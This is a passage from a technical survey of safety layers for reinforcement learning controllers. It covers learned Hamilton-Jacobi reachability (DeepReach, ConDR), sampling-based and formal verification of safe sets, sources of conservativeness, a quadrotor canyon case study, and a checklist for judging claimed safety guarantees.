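RCRL also trained a simulated four-legged robot with 112 observed values, compared with about six state variables for grid-based methods. But many of these values come from lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. Neighbouring beams often hit the same object, so the 112 values are not all independent state variables.

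Among systems that use neither lidar nor camera images, the largest in the survey by Ganai and colleagues is a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, far too many to compute the value function on a grid. The reported results measure how often the agents broke the rules in tests, but none proves that the learned set is safe.

### Training on the equation itself

If a designer has a model, the network does not need to learn from crashes. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains it directly on the HJ equation:

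1. Pick random states x and remaining times τ, up to a horizon T.
2. Calculate the network's value V(x, τ) and its derivatives at these points.
3. Insert them into the HJ equation. The result should be 0, and any difference from 0 is called the residual.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average size of the residual.

Training begins at τ = 0, where V must equal h, and gradually includes longer times. A later version sets V = h(x) + τN(x, τ), where N is the network's output, so V equals h exactly at τ = 0.

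DeepReach needs no discount because the horizon is finite. But its safe set then covers only that horizon.

A small average residual also does not guarantee that V has the right sign in every state. Training penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only an underestimate of V can make an unsafe state look safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepReach underestimated V in about half of all states for a pursuit between two aircraft described by six state variables. Most of these errors did not change whether a state was labelled safe, but DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe.

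ConDR changes training so that errors are mostly on the safe side. It sets V = h(x) + τ·softplus(N). Softplus is always positive, so V can never fall below the present violation, h(x). ConDR also penalises residuals on the dangerous side more heavily and uses a target safety margin of ε instead of 0. A further penalty keeps the network from labelling every state unsafe, as it did when Givens and colleagues left out both this penalty and the margin.

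They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation is never below the true V and at most ετ above it. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof does not cover the network itself. The tests used a horizon of 1. The collision rates are for aircraft that start in safe states and face a pursuer steered by a learned worst-case strategy:

| | No safety layer | DeepReach | ConDR |
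|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables: unsafe states labelled safe | – | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Three variables: safe states labelled unsafe | – | 0.59% | 0.71% |
| Three variables: collisions | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Six variables: unsafe states labelled safe | – | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Six variables: safe states labelled unsafe | – | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Six variables: collisions | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

With six variables, ConDR mislabelled only one unsafe state in about 1,700, yet 7.8% of the flights ended in a collision. One likely reason is that the layer intervenes at the boundary of the safe set, where wrong labels tend to occur. It also uses the gradient of V to choose its evasive action, and the gradient can be wrong even if the sign of V is right. The share of mislabelled states is therefore a poor guide to how often a layer will fail.

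For larger systems, no exact solution was available for comparison. With three cars and nine state variables, the collision rate was 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. With a quadrotor and 13 state variables, it was 8.5% without any layer, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. Some of these runs may have started in states where a collision was already unavoidable.

In all four systems, the vehicle can pass an obstacle or another vehicle on either side, so these systems test non-convex safe sets. But each network is trained for one kind of obstacle. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also gives the network the positions of nearby obstacles, modelled as disks. If there are too many disks, the method can replace two of them with one that covers both, which can only make the safe set smaller.

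### Checking a learned set with random samples

As with a grid, the layer can allow for errors of up to δ in V by requiring V ≤ −δ. But it is hard to find a δ that bounds the network's error in every state.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, estimate the failure rate from simulations. They draw N random states from the proposed safe set, simulate the learned controller from each one, and count the failures k. They then choose ε and β such that

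Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. With a confidence of at least 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is then at most ε.

If no sample fails, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, showing that at least 99.999% of the set is safe takes about 3.7 million simulations. The main advantage of sampling is that this number does not depend on how many state variables the system has.

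An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no failures, so a few bad samples could force the designer to shrink the set a lot. Lin and Bansal then allowed some failures. In a test with three cars and nine state variables, lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81. They also prove that split conformal prediction, a common way to turn errors on held-out samples into a probabilistic bound, reduces to the same kind of check.

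The guarantee applies to randomly drawn states. At 99.974%, up to 26 in 100,000 of them may be unsafe. A reinforcement learning agent does not visit states at random, so if the highest rewards lie near an unsafe patch, it may return there repeatedly. The check also assumes the simulator is correct, and it covers only the simulated period. The three-car model included no disturbances.

Givens and colleagues apply a similar bound to the residual instead of to simulated trajectories. From 200,000 samples, they calculate a bound δ that holds for 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence. When they tighten the threshold by the corresponding margin, the unsafe set of the 13-variable quadrotor fills 7.1% of the state space with ConDR and 12.4% with DeepReach. They do not regard the result as a formal certificate, because the theorem that turns δ into a safety guarantee requires the bound to hold everywhere.

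### Proving an error bound

A formal check covers every state, including those that random samples miss. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that either proves that the residual stays below a given bound throughout the domain or returns a possible counterexample. If the residual is at most ε₂ and the error at the final time is at most ε₁, the network's value differs from the true one by at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t). This bound is guaranteed for the model, even under its worst disturbance.

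They demonstrated the method on a mass on a line, with two state variables and a network of only 16 neurons. Certifying an error of at most 0.3 took 23 minutes. When they lowered the bound to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample within 22 seconds. After three more minutes of training, with extra samples near the counterexample, certification succeeded in 46 minutes. A bound of 0.243 took another 92 minutes, and the network could not reach 0.219.

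These errors are large because the function that defines the starting set is only −0.5 at its centre. Grid methods solve problems with two variables in well under a second, though usually without a proven error bound. Solanki and colleagues note that the problem quickly becomes harder to solve as the network grows.

### Proving that the set is safe

A safety layer can use a learned V even if it is a poor estimate of the worst violation, as long as the set where V(x) ≤ 0 lies in the constraint set and a known backup controller keeps the system inside it. A verifier can establish this by checking that every state in the set satisfies h(x) ≤ 0 and that V is still at most 0 after one step of the backup controller.

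Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network, search for states that violate one of two conditions, and retrain on those states. When the search finds no more, a mixed-integer linear program either proves that both conditions hold or returns another counterexample. They report that verifying even a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours. Retraining can also shrink the safe set to nothing.

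Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, look for whole regions of counterexamples instead of single points. The table compares their method with the search for single points by Yang and colleagues. It shows what share of the usable states each certified set contains and how long the whole procedure took:

| System | State variables | Search for points | Search for regions |
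|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 4 minutes | 97.4%, 2 minutes |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3%, 97 minutes | 94.6%, 21 minutes |
| Model racing car | 4 | no result in 150 minutes | 61.6%, 29 minutes |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 45.9%, 139 minutes | 45.0%, 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 133 minutes | 69.9%, 29 minutes |

The largest system has six state variables, about as many as a grid can handle. The percentages also make the sets look less conservative than they are, because a state counts as usable only if the backup controller keeps the system safe from there for 100 steps. This excludes states that only a better controller could save.

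The racing car's model is linear, with convex constraints and a convex range of steering commands, so its maximal safe set is convex. A constrained zonotope could approximate this set closely, so no network was needed.

The proof holds for a neural network that imitates the machine under the backup controller, and it assumes this imitation is exact inside the certified set. For the car, it also assumes the free corridor keeps its width. Clement and colleagues tested the layer in five simulated runs with random obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay. The car crashed in all five runs without the layer and in none with it.

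The backup controller alone crashed in four of the five runs, although the proof relies on it to keep the car safe. The changing corridor, the delay and the sensor errors all break the proof's assumptions. When the car left the certified set, the layer also applied braking that was not part of the verified controller. The layer's success in these runs therefore does not follow from the proof.

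## Measuring conservativeness and checking the safety guarantee

A safety layer that uses convex sets may reject most of the agent's actions for reasons unrelated to convexity. For example, its designer may have assumed too much wind or given the robot too few ways to escape. Replacing zonotopes with hybrid zonotopes would then slow the layer down and barely reduce the rejections. A robot may also avoid crashing because the agent is cautious or because a few test runs were lucky, so a lack of crashes does not prove that the safety guarantee holds.

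### Finding out why the layer rejects safe actions

To find the cause, a designer can change one part of the layer, hold the rest fixed, and count how many more states or actions the layer accepts. There are six main candidates:

- Set shape: replace the convex set with a union of convex sets or, for up to about five state variables, with an HJ solution for the same model and disturbances.
- Linearisation: divide the region into smaller ones and give each its own linear model, which has a smaller error.
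- Disturbance bounds: recompute the sets with bounds that fit measured disturbances more tightly.
- Time steps: halve the step in the reachability computation, but let the controller act as often as before.
- Order reduction: allow several times as many generators.
- Fallback plan: add another manoeuvre, such as swerving, or allow a longer plan.

Some of these versions will be too slow for the robot, but they only have to run once, on recorded data.

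Take the robot on a line with the obstacle at |x| ≤ 5 m. Slopes change its acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s², but the designer assumes 0.4 and uses one convex safe set. Within the same window as before, the safe areas are:

| Assumed disturbance | One convex set | Both pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s² | 480 | 960 |
| 0.2 m/s² | 495 | 990 |

Correcting the bound recovers 15 units, adding the second piece recovers 480, and doing both recovers 510. The combined gain is more than the sum because the better bound helps on both sides of the obstacle only if the layer keeps both pieces. A robot that always starts on the same side needs only one piece, so only the bound needs correcting for that robot.

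Removing a source of error altogether overstates how much conservativeness it causes. In the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + 0.5x³ + u + d, a linear model on the region |x| ≤ 0.8 gave a safe limit of 0.544. Ignoring the cubic term raises the limit to 0.8, but the exact limit is about 0.658 because the cubic term makes the system harder to control. A better model can therefore raise the limit by only about 0.114, not by the 0.256 gained from ignoring the term.

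A disturbance bound that is too small is worse than one that is too large. In the system x⁺ = 2x + u + d, assuming |d| ≤ w gives the safe interval |x| ≤ 1 − w, for w up to 0.5. If the true limit is 0.2, assuming 0.3 shrinks the interval from |x| ≤ 0.8 to |x| ≤ 0.7, while assuming 0.1 expands it to |x| ≤ 0.9, which includes unsafe states. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) derives a similar threshold for models learned with a Gaussian process, which puts an error band around its estimate. Once the band is wide enough to contain the true dynamics everywhere, the computed safe set is an inner approximation of the true one, and widening the band further only adds conservativeness. In practice, the designer has to estimate this width because the true dynamics are unknown.

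A designer can test the safety margin by making the simulated machine differ from its model. Givens and colleagues tested their learned safety layer, ConDR, this way in a pursuit between two aircraft. They made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same percentage, while the layer kept using the original speeds. The collision rate stayed about level until the change roughly matched the margin, for example 5% for a margin of 0.05, and then rose. Larger margins also made the computed unsafe set less accurate.

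### Errors from the computation itself

*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) derives a separate bound for each numerical error. One error arises between time steps, where the algorithm joins the sets at both times with straight lines and enlarges the result to cover the curved paths. If a robot brakes at 1 m/s², its position deviates from the straight line by up to 12.5 centimetres with one-second steps and 3.1 centimetres with half-second steps. This error affects only the current step, whereas errors from uncertain inputs and from order reduction accumulate.

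A common way to reduce a zonotope's order is to replace several generators with an axis-aligned box. For example, the generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) describe a hexagon of area 16, and the box around it has area 24. The program by Wetzlinger and colleagues halves the time step and keeps more generators until the total error stays below a user-set limit.

Finer settings do not always help. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) reports that the time step affects accuracy more than any other setting, but it also cautions against restructuring the sets too often, because each restructuring enlarges them.

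Wetzlinger and colleagues also compute an inner approximation of the forward reachable set, which can show whether a rejection was justified. If the inner approximation touches an obstacle, some allowed disturbance causes a collision in the model, so a more accurate computation can't make the plan safe. If only the outer approximation touches it, the program refines both sets and checks again.

### Errors from the fallback plan

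A layer can be conservative even if it never approximates the safe set with a simple shape. The predictive safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe need only a small safe set, in which every plan must end. A longer plan can reach this set from more states, so plan length partly determines what the layer forbids.

In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai decide whether a state is safe by simulating one learned fallback policy from it under several plausible values of properties such as the robot's mass. The resulting safe set can have any shape, but it excludes every state from which only a different policy would keep the robot safe. As the robot learns its true mass, the range of simulated values narrows and the set can grow.

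### What the usual measures hide

The most direct measure of conservativeness is the share of the maximal safe set that the layer retains. Calculating it requires the exact set, and the result depends on the region considered. Suppose the robot on the line is on a level floor, and a layer keeps it 20 metres further from the obstacle than necessary. The layer retains 52% of the safe positions within 50 metres of the origin, but 96% of those within 500 metres. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the agent.

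Researchers also report the overlap between the computed set and the exact one, which is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. This measure treats dangerous errors, which label an unsafe state as safe, the same as harmless ones. In the six-variable pursuit, DeepReach's unsafe set had a higher overlap than ConDR's (0.950 versus 0.924), although DeepReach made about 20 times as many dangerous errors.

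Counting only the dangerous errors is misleading too. Givens and colleagues trained one network that labelled every state unsafe, so it made no dangerous errors. Yet with this network as the safety layer, 34.8% of flights ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% without a safety layer. The layer always overrode the normal controller, presumably with poor evasive actions.

Comparing the methods is fairer when they are equally safe. Givens and colleagues shifted each network's threshold until it labelled at most 1% of unsafe states as safe. With three variables, ConDR's unsafe set then filled 8.82% of the state space and DeepReach's filled 9.00%, while the exact set fills 8.63%. With six variables, DeepReach's set was slightly smaller than ConDR's (7.60% compared with 7.63%), so ConDR had no advantage by this measure.

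The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which the layer changes the agent's action. Krasowski and colleagues found that a lower rate often went with a higher reward. But a rate can be low because the agent has learned to propose only cautious actions, and a high rate may be justified if the agent often proposes unsafe ones. For masking, they use a ratio of volumes instead, so its rate is not comparable with the rates for replacement and projection. The best way to compare two layers is to run the same recorded states and proposed actions through both.

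The average size of the corrections measures how far the layer moves the agent's actions, but not how those corrections affect later steps. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an action onto the boundary of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, and that the safe action set became very small after several unsafe proposals in a row. A larger first correction could have left the agent more safe actions to choose from later.

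Task success measures what the user cares about, but it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the layer. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) tested a layer on a simulated car that must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained DQN and SARSA with 30 runs each. For both algorithms, the layer raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 to 30. The number of runs that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28 for DQN but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the layer prevented some of the fast swings the car needs, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

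A designer should also record how often the layer finds no safe action, and whether this happened because the state was outside the safe set, the solver failed, or time ran out. If the safe set is robustly control invariant, even one such case means that an assumption was wrong or the computation failed. A layer that falls back on its previous plan can hide these cases, because the robot just brakes.

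### A drone in a canyon

Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. Air from the rotors reflects off the walls and disturbs the drone most where the canyon is narrowest. The model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and the agent chooses the thrust and two tilt angles.

For each proposed action, the layer uses zonotopes to compute where the drone could be over the next few time steps. This forward reachable set must avoid the walls and lie inside a backward reachable set, which should contain the states from which the drone can return to its current state. If either check fails, a standard linear controller takes over and the agent skips that training step.

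Hadjiloizou and colleagues compared two versions of the layer, flying each one five times. One assumed fixed worst-case disturbances. The other forecast the disturbance from recent measurements and set its bounds three standard deviations above and below the predicted mean. In the canyon, the average share of actions judged safe was 24.99% with the fixed bounds and 63.1% with the learned ones.

Both versions used zonotopes and the same linear model, so the gain came from the bounds, not the shape of the sets. The study did not test another shape or an HJ solution, so it does not show how many of the remaining rejections were due to the zonotopes or how many of the rejected actions were dangerous.

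Hadjiloizou and colleagues also averaged the percentages over cells, not over all actions. They divided the canyon into 2-centimetre cells, calculated the share of safe actions in each visited cell, and averaged those shares. If one cell contains a single safe action and another contains 99 unsafe ones, this average is 50%, although only 1% of the actions are safe. The two versions also checked different actions, since the agent was learning during the flights. Running the recorded actions from one set of flights through both versions would have isolated the effect of the bounds.

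It is also unclear whether the extra freedom was useful. The agent was learning to imitate the backup controller, and the study does not report that the extra freedom made it fly better.

The safety guarantee has several gaps:

- If disturbances follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. At 50 time steps per second, each component of the disturbance would exceed its bounds about 8 times a minute, even with a perfect forecast.
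- The linear model is accurate only for small tilt angles. Hadjiloizou and colleagues propose restricting the inputs and states to account for this, but they do not add a proven error bound to the disturbances.
- The layer does not check the backup controller's action, and the design of that controller assumes that there are no disturbances.

As noted earlier, the Minkowski difference in the printed formula for the backward set requires a point to stay in the target set for some disturbance, whereas the standard definition requires this for every disturbance. This is probably more than a misprint that left the flights unaffected. With the standard definition, the backward set would be empty, because the target is an infinitesimally small zonotope around the current state and no point can stay in it under every disturbance. The layer would then have rejected every action. It accepted many,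 so the program probably used the printed formula or one that the paper does not describe. Under the printed formula, the check establishes only that the drone can return if the disturbance is favourable.

### When a safety layer costs no performance

A safety layer does not have to reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a "perfect" safety filter. This filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one in every state of the maximal safe set and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action is safe if all possible next states lie in the maximal safe set.

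The theorem also assumes that training starts inside this set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. If an agent learns the best policy with the filter and keeps using it afterwards, the agent gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

To see why, let J(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, and let φ(s, a) be the filter's output for the proposed action a. Then

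J(s) = sup_a {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[J(s′)]},

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state after the filtered action. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as for an agent that chooses directly from the safe actions. Since γ is below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so both agents can earn the same reward.

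This step only requires that the filter can output every safe action. The linear ray mask can do this too if it uses the full safe action set, even though it changes actions that are already safe.

A filter that keeps only part of the maximal safe set cannot output every safe action. By the same proof, the agent can then do as well as the best policy that stays inside that part. The loss in return depends on where the best route lies, not on the size of the set. Suppose reaching a goal behind the pillar earns 100 points and takes 50 steps on the right or 80 on the left. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 60.5 points on the right and 44.8 on the left. Keeping the agent in a convex safe set on the left therefore lowers its return by 15.7 points, while an equally large set on the right causes no loss.

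A designer can also bound the loss. Suppose that in every state of the smaller set, the filter allows an action at most δ worse than the best safe action, with both valued as if the extra restriction were lifted from the next step on. Then the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 points per step can add up to 10 points.

Some of the layers described earlier do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The drone's layer changes as it learns new disturbance bounds. BRSL sometimes continues its previous plan, so its output depends on more than the current state and action, unless the designer treats the stored plan as part of the state. The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent learns, so it does not contradict the finding that projection can slow or prevent learning.

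Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle between walls. One filter simulated each proposed action and then up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy. It approved the action if the car could almost stop without a collision. In five training runs per task, the car never violated a constraint, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter. The filter rejects some safe actions, those after which only a different fallback could save the car, but the agents evidently did not need them to do well in these two tasks.

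### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. Does every approximation err on the safe side, including those made during order reduction? For grid solutions and neural networks, this requires a proven error bound. Simulating the worst disturbances from the edge of the safe set can disprove a guarantee but cannot prove it.

2. Does the model cover everything the machine might do? Krasowski and colleagues recommend checking that the model's predictions contain all recorded behaviour, but this does not rule out larger errors elsewhere. If the designer learns a safe set from data, the same data cannot also certify it, because the set may look safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect fresh data for the certification. A probabilistic guarantee also needs a time span. If the chance of failure is 0.01% per step and the steps are independent, a robot that takes ten steps per second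 has a 45% chance of failing within ten minutes.

3. What happens at the end of the plan? A verified controller must be able to keep the system safe from there, which the short plans in the traffic tests by Kochdumper and colleagues did not ensure. It also matters what counts as safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for passive or legal safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions that others cause.

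4. Does the layer always answer in time? The slowest computation matters, not the average. If the layer misses its deadline, the robot needs a fallback that is already available. The computation must also start from where the robot will be when the new action begins. At 4 m/s, a robot travels 24 centimetres in 60 milliseconds.

5. Does the robot perceive its surroundings accurately enough? The guarantee holds only if measurement errors stay within the assumed bounds and the sensors detect every relevant obstacle. Suppose a robot measures a speed of 4 m/s with an error of up to 0.1 m/s, and its distance from a wall with an error of up to 0.3 metres. With 1.8 m/s² of guaranteed braking, it needs a measured distance of at least 4.97 metres, not 4.44. In the canyon study, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights did not test whether the drone could have relied on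 its own sensors.
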